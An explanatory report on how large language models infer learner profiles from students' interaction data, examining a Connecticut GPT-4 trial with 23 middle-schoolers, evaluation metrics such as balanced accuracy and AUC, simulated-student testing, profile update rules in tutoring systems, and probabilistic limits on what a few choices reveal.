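# Inferring learner profiles from interaction data with large language models: accuracy, reliability and the risks for children

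## What a learner profile is and how its accuracy is judged

A learner profile is a description of one student that a teaching system uses to adapt its lessons. Educational software has kept such descriptions since the 1970s, mostly as scores against a list of skills. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write one in ordinary prose from very little information.

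*Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi, 2024) describes a trial with 23 students aged 11 to 13 at a Connecticut middle school. Each student read two short paragraphs about the water cycle and chose the one they preferred. Both contained the same facts, but one suited readers who like to go step by step and the other suited readers who want the whole picture first. The students made similar choices for climate change, photosynthesis and the states of matter. From these four choices, GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, wrote a short description of how each student likes to learn. A second GPT-4 model then rewrote science texts to match that description or, for a comparison group, to contradict it.

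Interaction data is anything a system records while a student uses it, such as choices, answers, timings and messages typed to a chatbot. A learner profile is a description of the student based on that data. The profiler is the language model, or the particular call to it, that turns the data into the profile. Researchers call the wider field learner modelling, and it is decades older than language models.

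### What a profile can contain

*User Models for Adaptive Hypermedia and Adaptive Educational Systems* (Brusilovsky and Millán, 2007), a survey of adaptive systems, listed five things that such systems commonly recorded about a person: knowledge, interests, goals, background and individual traits. For judging accuracy, it is better to divide a profile into knowledge, preferences, lasting dispositions and personal attributes, because each requires a different kind of evidence to verify.

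Knowledge covers what a student can do, such as adding fractions with different denominators, and the mistakes the student makes consistently. It can change within a single lesson as the student learns or forgets, and a teacher can check it by setting another problem. Preferences include how the student likes to have things explained, as well as interests and goals. The student is usually the best authority on these, so the natural way to check them is to ask the student.

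Lasting dispositions, such as persistence, are harder to judge. Calling a child persistent means predicting what the child will do over months, and one session is weak evidence for that. Guesses about personal attributes such as age, first language or a disability are easy to score because somebody usually has a record of the true answer, but the student may never have chosen to disclose that information.

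A profile statement such as "Gives up quickly on word problems" might reflect weak reading, a dislike of word problems or a general lack of persistence, and a teacher would respond differently to each. The Connecticut profiles covered only preferences. Vaccaro and colleagues designed the task so that students had no opportunity to share private information with the model.

### From tests and questionnaires to free text

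The simplest of the older systems put a student's knowledge on a single scale. MetaDoc, which taught the UNIX operating system, sorted its users into novices, beginners, intermediates and experts, then showed or hid parts of each page accordingly. A single grade can't show that a person is expert in one part of a subject and lost in another. Designers therefore turned to the overlay model, which divides the subject into small pieces and stores an estimate of the student's knowledge of each, at first as a yes or no and later as a probability. Bug models also recorded common misconceptions, so they could explain an error as well as detect it, but Brusilovsky and Millán judged them much harder to build and found that few systems used them.

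To fill in these models, designers relied on tests and on statistics. A standard tool is item response theory, which estimates a student's skill and a question's difficulty on the same scale. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the student's skill, d is the question's difficulty and a expresses how sharply the question separates weaker students from stronger ones. When skill equals difficulty the chance is 50%. With a set to 1, a student whose skill lies one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance. Knowledge tracing, in its Bayesian and later its neural-network ("deep") form, follows the student through time: it estimates from past answers whether the student has mastered a skill or will answer the next question correctly.

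Designers used psychological tests to assess personality and learning style. They asked the student, a teacher or an administrator about the student's background because, according to Brusilovsky and Millán, it was "nearly impossible to deduce by simply watching the user work".

Language models can infer a learner profile from free text, such as a conversation, whereas older systems needed answers in a fixed format. They also need no training data from the school. A developer describes the task in a prompt and gets a profile back, which researchers call zero-shot use. In few-shot use, the prompt also contains some correctly labelled examples.

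Some systems combine older methods with language models. *Empowering Personalized Learning through a Conversation-based Tutoring System with Student Modeling* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a tutor for SAT writing questions that began with a survey and a 15-question test. The system used item response theory to estimate the student's skill from the test results, then picked the three exercises closest to that estimate in difficulty. After each session, GPT-4 summarized the student's knowledge, motivation and learning style, and the summary shaped the instructions for the next session. *DeepTutor* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system for university material that relies more on the language model. Three software agents search the records of earlier sessions and maintain a written profile with separate parts for the student's history, recurring confusions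 and notes on how to tutor better.

Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* that a language model by itself maintains no explicit, data-driven estimate of what a student knows over time, and that its judgments are too coarse to guide teaching. A system like DeepTutor answers part of this objection because it stores a profile between sessions, but that doesn't show that the profile is correct.

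### What current products keep

Profiles like this are already in use. Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the non-profit Khan Academy, keeps "User Insights", which consist of summaries of a student's chats, further summaries derived from them, and a list of interests. Chats stay viewable for up to 365 days, but the insights may remain until someone deletes the account, so the profile can outlast the conversations behind it. Khan Academy's *New! Personalized AI Learning with Khanmigo Interests* presented the interests list as an opt-in feature that students could edit. The settings guide for Khan Academy's redesigned site lists only a choice of voice under the Khanmigo tab. According to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, it has also started to give Khanmigo data on each student's mastery of a skill and its prerequisites, so the tutor does not have to guess.

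ChatGPT's study mode can use what it remembers of a user's learning goals, preferred style of explanation and past topics, according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about them, though OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* notes that it may omit details. Flint, which makes an assistant for schools, used to give new users a short questionnaire about their role, grade levels, subjects and goals. It has replaced this with memories the assistant saves during chats, including learning preferences, study methods and hobbies.

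None of these help pages gives a figure for how often the stored descriptions are right. Measuring this requires comparing the profiles with an independent answer.

### The Felder-Silverman scales

For learning preferences, researchers have often taken that answer from a scheme that Richard Felder and Linda Silverman published in 1988 for teachers of engineering. It places learners on four scales, which Felder and Spurlin (2005), in *Applications, Reliability and Validity of the Index of Learning Styles*, define roughly as follows:

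- Sensing learners like facts and procedures; intuitive learners like theories and underlying meanings.
- Visual learners prefer pictures, diagrams and flow charts; verbal learners prefer written or spoken explanations.
- Active learners try things out and enjoy working in groups; reflective learners think things through, alone or with one familiar partner.
- Sequential learners move in small steps; global learners take in the whole and advance in large leaps.

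The accompanying questionnaire, the Index of Learning Styles, has 44 two-option questions, eleven for each scale. A student who chooses the active option six times out of eleven is classified as active, as is one who chooses it all eleven times. Felder and Spurlin stress that the scales are continua and that many students fall near the middle. Among 87 electrical engineering students at Ryerson University in 2000, 58% had only a mild preference on the active-reflective scale. Felder and Spurlin expected such students to shift readily between categories. They also wrote that the aim was not to label individual students and fit instruction to the labels, although a profiler does something close to this. Whether students learn more when teaching matches their style is a separate and disputed question.

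In the Connecticut trial, Vaccaro and colleagues used the four scales but replaced visual/verbal with a contrast between imagery and no imagery, because the materials were text. In the other main study, *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, from Clemson University, Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026) dropped the visual/verbal scale for the same reason and kept the other three. They analysed data from 153 undergraduates who had filled in the questionnaire and then worked through a problem with a chatbot. They asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, to infer each student's questionnaire result from the chat alone.

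### Accuracy and its traps

In the Clemson study, researchers score each inferred profile against the student's questionnaire result, which serves as the reference label. Accuracy is the share of students whose inferred profile matches this label. It is the most familiar measure, but it is easy to misread.

In a class of 75 sensing learners and 25 intuitive learners, a profiler that ignores the data and labels everyone as sensing is 75% accurate. The accuracy achieved by giving every student the most common label is called the majority-class baseline. Judged by accuracy alone, a profiler that does not beat this baseline is no better than one that gives every student that label.

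This problem shows up in recall, which is the share of students who truly have a label to whom the profiler gives it. In the example, recall is 100% for sensing learners and zero for intuitive ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, here 50%, the same as tossing a coin would be expected to score. Now suppose a second profiler correctly identifies 60 of the 75 sensing learners and 15 of the 25 intuitive ones. Its accuracy is also 75%, but its recalls are 80% and 60%, so its balanced accuracy is 70%. This profiler can partly tell the two groups apart. However, it also labels 15 sensing learners as intuitive, so half of the 30 students with the intuitive label are mislabelled. Recall for intuitive learners does not show this error, because it counts only the students who truly are intuitive.

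In the Clemson sample, 114 of the 153 students (74.5%) were sensing learners, almost the same share as in the imaginary class. When Zamanifard and colleagues included 60 labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4o correctly identified 112 of the 114 sensing learners and none of the 39 intuitive ones. Its accuracy was 73%, but its balanced accuracy was 49%.

Studies of knowledge often use another measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), because their models produce a probability that the student will answer the next question correctly. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three questions a student gets right, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two the student gets wrong. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the model orders five correctly,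 so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Hooshyar and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.83 for deep knowledge tracing on a large public dataset. AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a model can have a high AUC and still greatly overestimate every student's chance of answering correctly.

### Reliability and validity

All of these measures treat the reference label as the truth, but a questionnaire only approximates it. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same student agree. For the Index of Learning Styles, Felder and Spurlin collected studies in which students took the questionnaire twice. Over four weeks, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across the four scales, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Over eight months, in another group, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.68. Even an excellent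 profiler would disagree with some labels that change this much, especially for students near the middle of a scale, where one changed answer can flip the label. These changes would not explain why a profiler finds none of the intuitive learners.

The profiler's own reliability also needs testing. Zamanifard and colleagues set their models to the least random output, so that the same chat would tend to produce the same label. A harder test is whether two chats with the same student, on different days or topics, lead to the same profile. Their study could not test this because each Clemson student completed only one chat.

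Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to. High reliability does not guarantee it, since the profiler that labels everybody as sensing gives the same result every time, whether or not the label is right. Felder and Spurlin support the validity of the Index with group differences that the theory predicts. At the University of São Paulo, 86% of civil engineering students were classified as sensing learners, against 68% in electrical engineering, a more abstract field. These figures are reasonable evidence that the scale describes groups, though they come from a paper co-written by one of the questionnaire's creators, and they don't show how often the label is right for an individual student.

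The evidence needed to validate a profile also depends on what the profile describes. If a twelve-year-old picks the paragraph with more imagery, that is direct evidence that the child prefers that paragraph. Showing that the child learns better from imagery would require a test of learning, which Vaccaro and colleagues did not give.

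## From a child's choices to a written profile

In the Connecticut trial, researchers ran the whole process with real children. They have published their prompts, some of the profiles and the results of a rehearsal with simulated students, so readers can follow each step and see where a profile gained content that did not come from the child's choices.

### Four pairs of paragraphs

*Multi-Agentic LLMs for Personalizing STEM Texts* (Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi, 2025), the journal version, gives the fullest account of the trial. The team first had GPT-4 write the four pairs of science paragraphs, with the two paragraphs in each pair at opposite ends of one Felder-Silverman scale. Students saw each pair on a screen, with a picture that was the same for everyone, and clicked on the paragraph they preferred. A note on the screen said there was no correct response.

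Each scale used one pair of paragraphs on one topic. If a student picked the step-by-step paragraph about the water cycle, it is therefore unclear whether they would also prefer that style for photosynthesis, or whether they chose the paragraph because of a single well-written sentence.

Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi (2025), in *Transforming K-12 STEM Education with Personalized Learning through Large Language Models (Fundamental)*, give practical reasons for using a learning-style scheme, though they knew that researchers have heavily criticized such schemes. The four scales produced texts that differed in distinct ways, and GPT-4 had already learned the vocabulary in training, so a school would not need a specially trained model. The team regarded preferences as overlapping and changeable, and meant the scales only as a source of varied texts, not as a way to sort children into fixed types.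 Their prompt, however, asked GPT-4 to describe the student's learning style.

### The profiler and the rewriter

For each profile, GPT-4 received two messages. The first was a standing instruction to act as an experienced science teacher who knows the Felder-Silverman scheme and to write a profile of three or four short sentences, addressing the student as "you" and using no big words. The profile was not to mention the paragraphs or use them as justification. The message also noted that the student probably did not fall at the extremes of the scheme, and it ended with a sample profile of a practical, step-by-step learner who prefers reading and writing to pictures and likes to think alone before talking to others.

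The second message contained all eight paragraphs and the student's four choices, described as made "in accordance with their learning style". Whether children's choices follow a learning style is an open question, but the prompt presented it as fact. The prompt also didn't give GPT-4 the option to leave out a scale when there was little evidence for it. A teacher looking at four clicks might write "seems to like things in order, can't tell about the rest", but GPT-4 had to write a full description of the student every time. Because it was not allowed to justify the description, readers could not tell which choice each sentence was based on.

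Vaccaro and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 1.0, so the same input can produce slightly different output each time. They present this as flexibility, saying that each profile is unique to its student and that a student could look at several and keep the best. But four two-way choices allow only 16 different inputs. If two children make the same four choices, any difference between their profiles comes from the model's randomness and gives a teacher no information about the children.

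A second GPT-4 call, the rewriter, took the finished profile and a science text and produced a version of about the same length, under a hundred words, in simple but academic language. In the published example, it turned a stiff encyclopedia paragraph on electric current into one that opens by comparing current to a stream of tiny charged particles moving through a wire. The rewriter received the profile but not the student's choices, so any error in the profile could carry over into the text.

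A simpler design would skip the profile and give the four choices directly to the rewriter. Friday, Vaccaro and Zaghi (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Early Study Optimization in Educational Research*, tested both designs a hundred times each on simulated students, who picked the rewritten text significantly more often when the rewriter worked from a profile (p < .001). A written profile also has the advantage that a child or teacher can read it and object.

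### A true profile and its opposite

The program produced two profiles for every student. It generated the "true" profile from the student's four choices, and the "opposite" profile by reversing all four and running the profiler again. "True" refers only to where the profile came from, since nobody had yet checked it with the student.

One published true profile describes a student who learns best from clear, organized information, prefers details and facts, likes steps and sequences, appreciates pictures and diagrams, and often likes working with others and talking about ideas. The opposite profile for the same student describes someone who likes the big picture and broad connections, enjoys examples and stories, takes in a lot of information when reading and writing, and has fun working in groups.

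GPT-4 described both versions of this student as liking group work. The two profiles should have differed on this point, because one of the four reversed choices concerned the active-reflective scale. At least one of the two sentences about groups therefore cannot have followed from the choice.

The profile's reference to pictures and diagrams is also doubtful. The two texts behind it differed only in whether they used imagery, so choosing the one with imagery showed at most that a student liked vivid description. Diagrams belong to the visual-verbal scale of the original Felder-Silverman scheme, which the prompt named and GPT-4 had learned about in training.

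### The trial

The team ran the trial in February and March 2024 at one school in a mostly affluent part of Connecticut. School administrators wrote to the parents of all seventh- and eighth-graders, roughly 200 to 250 students. Parents signed up 24 students, and one withdrew. The researchers then randomly assigned 12 students to the experimental group and 11 to the control group, balancing the groups by gender.

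After the four choices, each student saw two more pairs of paragraphs, on new topics. One paragraph in each pair was generic and the same for everyone. The other was personalized to fit the student's true profile in the experimental group, or the opposite profile in the control group. GPT-4 had rewritten the generic paragraphs too, so that both options would have a similar tone. The students did not know which group they were in. If the profiles were at least partly accurate, the experimental group would mostly pick the personalized paragraphs and the control group would mostly pick the generic ones. A student's choice score is the number of personalized paragraphs picked, from 0 to 2.

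| Group | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental: texts fitted to the true profile (12 students) | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Control: texts fitted to the opposite profile (11 students) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.73 |

The difference is in the direction the team predicted, but it is weak evidence. The 2024 preprint reported a one-sided p-value of .059, meaning that if the profiles made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would still occur about 6% of the time. A two-sided test, which also counts gaps in the other direction, would roughly double that figure.

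Later that year, a conference brief, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Personalized Text Content for Middle School Science Students* (Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi, 2024), reported a different analysis with p = .085. It used ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes with ordered steps such as 0, 1 and 2. The journal version keeps this analysis and gives an odds ratio of 4.37 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 23.45). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a very large benefit.

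The journal article overstates the effect by describing the ratio as students being 4.37 times "more likely" to prefer the personalized text. The experimental group picked the personalized paragraph 1.7 times as often as the control group, in 15 of 24 choices (63%) compared with 8 of 22 (36%). Vaccaro and colleagues ask readers to interpret the results "with extreme caution" and not to generalize from them.

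### Whether students recognized themselves

A choice between two texts tests the profiler and the rewriter together, but the last part of the session tested the profile more directly. Each student read the true and the opposite profile, unlabeled and in random order, and picked the one that better described their preferences. Fourteen of the 23 picked the true one. If every student had guessed, there would still have been about a one in five chance of at least 14 picking it, and the difference from chance was not significant in the team's two-sided test (p = .405).

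Nine students picked the opposite profile. Seven of them gave reasons that drew on themes from the descriptions, so those seven probably had not clicked at random. One wrote or said, "I enjoy straightforward, factual information because it makes more sense." This student's true profile described someone who likes big-picture connections and explanations that feel more like a story than a list. The opposite profile described someone who learns best when facts and steps come in a clear order. The student's reason fits the opposite profile better, although the true profile also mentioned an appreciation for clear, straightforward facts "at times".

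Vaccaro and colleagues conclude from these answers that the profiler may need more data, such as interviews, surveys or past achievement. They may well be right, but the choices may also have been misleading, because a child can like a particular paragraph for reasons unrelated to a general preference.

The wording of the profiles makes the test harder to interpret. If both descriptions mention group work, the child has one fewer difference to judge by, and phrases such as "at times" make the other differences less clear. Vague profiles would make even a very self-aware child more likely to guess. Some of the failures may therefore reflect vague writing rather than a wrong inference. The distinction matters little for a tutoring program, which has nothing to adapt to if a child can't tell a description from its opposite.

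### How simulated students produced a score of 79

The profiler had looked much better in testing, before any child took part. *Designing and Testing AI-Based Text Personalization Tools* (Vaccaro, Friday and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation with five GPT-4 agents. The first invented a student's profile, and the second made the choices as that student. The third, the profiler, inferred a profile from those choices, and the fourth, the rewriter, adapted a text to it. The fifth, the judge, compared the invented and inferred profiles and scored their similarity from 0 to 100. The team ran a hundred trials every time it changed a prompt and used the scores to decide which changes to keep.

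The average score was 79 with the GPT-4 version that the team later used in the school. To check the judge, Friday and Vaccaro each scored a hundred pairs of profiles. The three sets of scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.710 (95% confidence interval 0.620 to 0.785), where 1 is perfect agreement. The journal article takes this as a sign that the judge, "and thus the Profiler agent, performed well".

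The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. The correlation shows that GPT-4 judges how closely two texts resemble each other much as two researchers do. It could be just as high for a model that writes poor profiles, as long as GPT-4 and the researchers agreed on which profiles were bad.

To give the 79 a baseline, Friday and colleagues also ran the profiler on random choices and on reversed choices and had the judge score those profiles. Profiles based on random choices scored 62.5 points, and those based on reversed choices scored 34.35. The random score is this high partly because a random profile will be right about half the scales and partly because all these profiles are written in similar terms. The profile based on the student's actual choices scored 16.5 points higher than the random baseline. The journal article reports the 79 but not the 62.5.

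The same comparison changes the ranking of the six models in the simulation:

| Model | Actual choices | Random choices | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.05 | 68.05 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 77.68 | 64.32 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 preview (used in the trial) | 79.00 | 62.50 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.05 | 58.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.90 | 61.40 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 68.80 | 55.10 | 13.7 |

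GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 69. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored almost as well with random choices, so its score reflected almost nothing about the student, while GPT-4o's reflected a fair amount. Friday and colleagues report that performance generally fell with newer GPT-4 models and suspect that these need a lower temperature. The prompts may also have contributed, since the team had tuned them to the November 2023 version. OpenAI has since replaced all six models, so the table is a poor guide to how a current model would score.

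An earlier design shows how much the score depends on the set-up. With three pairs of paragraphs and fewer limits on what a profile could contain, it averaged about 95. The team dropped that design because the content of the invented profiles varied too much between runs, and tied the profiles to the Felder-Silverman scales instead.

The larger problem is that the simulation removed the uncertainty from the choices. The simulated student was a language model instructed to choose according to a written profile. In the final version, that profile used the Felder-Silverman scales, as did the profiler and the judge that compared the two descriptions. The simulated student was therefore certain to have a learning style, whereas a real child might pick a paragraph because it looks shorter or mentions the sea. Friday and colleagues acknowledge that language models can't reproduce human complexity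 or changes of mood, and recommend simulation only for the early stages of a study.

With the model used in the trial, simulated students chose the personalized text 88% of the time. The children in the experimental group chose it 63% of the time, or in 15 of 24 choices. If each choice had independently had an 88% chance of being the personalized text, a result of 15 or fewer would occur about once in 800 trials.

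### What 23 students can settle

Comparing the two groups makes the profiler look more useful than it would be in a classroom. The team gave the control group texts fitted to the opposite profile to heighten the contrast, which is a reasonable way to look for a faint signal in a small sample. But a school would be choosing between a fitted text and an ordinary one, and the only evidence on that comparison is that the experimental group chose the fitted text 15 times out of 24. Random choices would produce a result at least that high about 15% of the time.

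It is also unclear whether the profiles described individual children. If most twelve-year-olds like concrete, orderly texts, most true profiles would lead to such texts and most opposite profiles to the reverse. The experimental group would then score higher even if the system had written the same popular profile for everybody. This is another form of the majority-class problem. A third group, reading texts fitted to another student's profile, would have shown whether the benefit came from fitting texts to the individual child or to the age group. The simulation included a comparison with random choices, but the trial had no equivalent.

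However, the trial was too small to show that the profiler doesn't work. Fourteen out of 23 is compatible with a true recognition rate of about 39% to 80%. If the true rate were 70%, which would be modest but possibly useful, a test with 23 students would reach statistical significance only about 44% of the time.

The texts students had just read may also have swayed their answers. The experimental group had read two texts fitted to their true profile, and 9 of the 12 students picked that profile. The control group had read texts fitted to the opposite profile, and 6 of the 11 picked the opposite. So 15 of the 23 students chose the profile that matched the texts they had just read, one more than chose the profile based on their own choices. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = .147), but recent exposure explains the data about as well as self-recognition does. Asking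 students to choose a profile before they read the test texts would have avoided this ambiguity.

Vaccaro and colleagues call the study exploratory and list most of its other limits. The families were volunteers from one well-off area, each child took part in a single short session, and the texts were introductory. They also quote a student who worried that some versions of a text had more detail than others, so a test might ask about something missing from a student's version.

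### Updating a profile after each session

The Connecticut profiles stayed the same for the whole session. The team suggests that a working system could revise them with every passage a student selects, and several newer systems do revise their profiles as they go. The basic rule is

new profile = model(old profile, new data)

The model receives the old profile instead of the earlier records, so it does not have to reread months of data, but it also cannot see the original evidence. Suppose a student picks a step-by-step paragraph in the first session because the other paragraph contained an unfamiliar word. The profile now includes the sentence "You like steps". In the second session the model receives this sentence but not the click behind it, and nothing in the sentence shows that it is based on a single choice. If the new data contain no evidence about this preference, the model will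 probably copy the sentence into the next version, and after ten sessions it looks like a well-established fact.

GenMentor, a tutor for adults who want to learn skills for their work, uses this rule. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-powered Multi-agent Framework for Goal-oriented Learning in Intelligent Tutoring System*, write it as

U_t = LLM(U_{t−1}, I_t)

where U_t is the profile after session t and I_t is the record of that session, including quiz scores, time spent and the learner's comments. The first profile comes from a résumé or similar information, together with the skills that the person's goal requires and the person still lacks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inaccurate and rely on later sessions to refine it.

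However, the profile influences later sessions, so they are not independent evidence. If a learner seems to favour interactive exercises, GenMentor offers more of them. The learner then spends more time on exercises, partly because there are more to do, and the system treats time spent on an activity as one sign of preference. A learner who would have preferred written explanations gets fewer chances to show it.

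GenMentor also uses the profile to simulate the learner's reactions to a lesson, which help the system revise it before the real person sees it. If the profile contains the wrong preferences, the simulated learner will have them too and is likely to approve a lesson that suits those preferences. The tests so far don't show how often this happens. Twenty employees who had all used the system before rated how well the changing profile matched them at 4.1 out of 5 on average. These ratings are adults' opinions, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the profiles would be for children.

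Pxplore, a system from Tsinghua University that plans a student's next lessons, keeps better records of its evidence. *Personalized Learning Path Planning through Goal-Driven Learner State Modeling* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a student record in which each goal or motive has a description, a measure, the supporting evidence, a confidence value and a status. In one entry, the system infers from the message "Skip this page, teacher" that the student wants control over the course, with a confidence of 0.80. A teacher who saw this entry could disagree, since the student might simply have read the page already. The Connecticut prompt ruled out this kind of check.

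Pxplore's update step changes the status of entries whose measure the student has met and adds new entries. The published rule has no step for deleting an entry that was wrong from the start. A separate part of the system sorts each student into one of four types, such as "Struggler", and adjusts the lesson's tone and support to match. Two human annotators and three language models rated Pxplore's profiles more highly than those from a single GPT-4o prompt. Lim and colleagues did not report checking the profiles with the students.

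An update rule can also preserve an error by itself, whatever the model does. The clearest case is ECNUClaw, an open-source study companion for school students that Zhou, Li and Zhang (2026), in *ECNUClaw*, describe. Among other things it records the student's level on Bloom's taxonomy, a ladder of thinking skills that starts with remembering and rises through understanding and applying to analysing and beyond. The program detects the level from keywords. "What is" counts as remembering, "why" as understanding and "how to solve" as applying. It then stores the highest level it has found in the conversation:

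level = max(levels detected in the conversation)

A student who copies the words "how to solve" from a worksheet heading therefore counts as "applying", and no later message in that conversation can lower the level, even if the student says they don't know what a fraction is. At this level, the companion offers varied practice and pushes the student towards analysis. Longer conversations make a false trigger more likely. If each message had a 5% chance of triggering "applying" by accident, the chance of at least one false trigger in 20 messages would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

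Other parts of the ECNUClaw profile can rise or fall. The score for self-efficacy, the student's belief in their own ability, falls when words such as "can't", "wrong" or "stupid" appear and rises with phrases such as "got it". This score is fragile too because it relies on keyword matching. For example, "I can't wait to start" contains a word that lowers it.

All subjects share one profile, so a student who has had a frustrating hour with fractions gets a science lesson with few numbers in it. The designers intend this to help the student, but it also means that an error in the profile from a mathematics lesson affects the science lesson. Zhou and colleagues name keyword matching as the system's most significant limitation and plan to replace it with an analysis of meaning. They have not yet run a trial, and they state that they have no evidence yet that the profile converges on an accurate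 picture of the student.

A capable language model would not make the crude keyword errors, but research on how models maintain their own notes suggests that mistakes would still last. In *LLM-as-RNN* (2026), a model kept a running memory and revised it after feedback on each prediction. In a test that followed records from one visit to the next, 45.2% of wrong predictions were still followed by another wrong one at the next step. A tutor that has noted a child's love of stories may never get such feedback.

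Many systems also tend to keep what they have stored. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how language models fabricate user profiles, had models update a user's profile over eight rounds of conversation. The researchers instructed the models not to remove earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, wording chosen to mirror the memory systems in real products. They warn that this makes profiles likely to grow by design, so they treat the experiment as a pilot. The wording matters a great deal for learner profiles, because children rarely contradict an entry such as "likes working in groups" explicitly and instead just stop joining in or work happily alone.

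One remedy is to stop building each profile on the last one. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a stored error that affects what a model does next and one that also gets written into new memories. Its proposed method keeps the raw records, writes a summary when a task calls for one, and discards the summary afterwards. Applied to students, the rule would become

profile = model(all data so far)

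and an early misreading would get a fresh look each time. This requires the system to keep children's original answers and messages for longer, which has its own privacy costs. It also conflicts with how products such as Khanmigo work now: once a summary has outlasted its chats, a teacher can't compare it with what the student wrote.

Rereading everything also has a technical weakness, because the model receives old evidence alongside the new. *When Context Changes* (2026) gave models a series of updates to the same piece of information and then asked for its current value. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both far newer than the model in the Connecticut trial, sometimes answered with an outdated value, although they made no mistakes when given only the current state. A profiler that rereads a year of a child's work could make the same error and describe the child as they were months earlier.

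## How much a few choices can reveal

Some of the mistakes in the Connecticut profiles would have occurred with any profiler, because four clicks contain very little information about a child. Basic probability shows how little, without reference to any language model.

### The limit set by the data

Four choices between two paragraphs can turn out in 16 ways, so they can separate at most 16 kinds of child. Even that requires every choice to reflect a real preference. Suppose instead that each child has a preference on all four scales but follows it only 70% of the time, and otherwise picks the other paragraph because it looks shorter or mentions an animal. A profile that takes each choice at face value is then right about any one scale 70% of the time, and right about all four with a probability of

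0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

About three in four children would get a profile with a mistake on at least one of the four scales, compared with 15 in 16 if the profiles were guessed at random.

The 70% is an assumption, but results from adults suggest that it isn't too pessimistic. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), 500 adults rated their preferences about a flight's price, duration, departure time and number of stops. They then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds, with instructions to stay consistent with their ratings. Their choices matched the flight their ratings implied only 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. Choosing between three options is harder than choosing between two, but these adults were applying preferences they had stated minutes earlier.

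The obvious remedy is to ask more often and go with the majority. If each choice independently follows the preference 70% of the time, the results are:

| Choices per scale | Choices in total | One scale right | All four scales right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 70% | 24% |
| 3 | 12 | 78% | 38% |
| 9 | 36 | 90% | 66% |
| 15 | 60 | 95% | 81% |

Profiles become more accurate only slowly as a learner makes more choices. A third of them would still contain an error after 36 choices, which is a lot to ask of a twelve-year-old.

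### When one group is larger

The table treats the two ends of each scale as equally common, which they often aren't. In the Clemson sample, 25.5% of students were intuitive learners and the rest were sensing learners. Suppose a student from such a group picks the paragraph written for intuitive learners. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with the size of the groups:

P(intuitive | intuitive choice) = (0.255 × 0.7) / (0.255 × 0.7 + 0.745 × 0.3) ≈ 0.44

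The student is still more likely to be a sensing learner. Out of 1,000 students, about 179 of the 255 intuitive learners would pick that paragraph, but so would about 224 of the 745 sensing learners. A second intuitive choice raises the probability that the student is an intuitive learner to 65%, and a third raises it to 81%. A single sensing choice makes it 87% likely that the student is a sensing learner.

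A profiler that labels students according to one choice is right 70% of the time, less often than one that ignores the choice and calls everyone a sensing learner (74.5%). A developer who tunes a profiler for accuracy on so little data will therefore push it towards the majority label, even though balanced accuracy falls from 70% to 50%. Storing the probability, such as "44% likely to be intuitive, up from 26%", lets later sessions build on evidence that either label would partly discard.

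### Reliability and the number of choices

Test designers usually express the benefit of more questions with the Spearman-Brown formula. If a single choice has reliability r, the combined score from k choices has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If two choices by the same student on the same scale correlate at 0.2, a single choice has a reliability of 0.2. Four choices then have a reliability of 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5, and sixteen have a reliability of 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. The 0.2 is close to the correlation in the earlier example, which is (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16 when the two groups are equally large and choices follow the preference 70% of the time. The Index of Learning Styles has eleven questions on each scale, which would give a reliability of 0.73 if each question were as reliable as one of these choices.

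In this formula, k is the number of choices on the same scale. The Connecticut students made one choice on each of four scales, so each statement in a profile is only as reliable as a single choice.

The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated. If the step-by-step paragraph were always the shorter one, sixteen choices would measure very reliably which children like short paragraphs. More choices would then make the profile more consistent but not more accurate.

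### What a stronger model can add

If two children with different preferences click on the same four paragraphs, the profiler receives the same input for both, and no amount of computation can tell them apart. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality:

I(child; profile) ≤ I(child; choices)

Here, *I* is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, so settling all four scales takes four bits. A choice that follows the preference 70% of the time gives 0.12 bits, and four such choices together give less than half a bit. A stronger model may write a longer and more convincing profile from them, but the extra detail can't come from the child.

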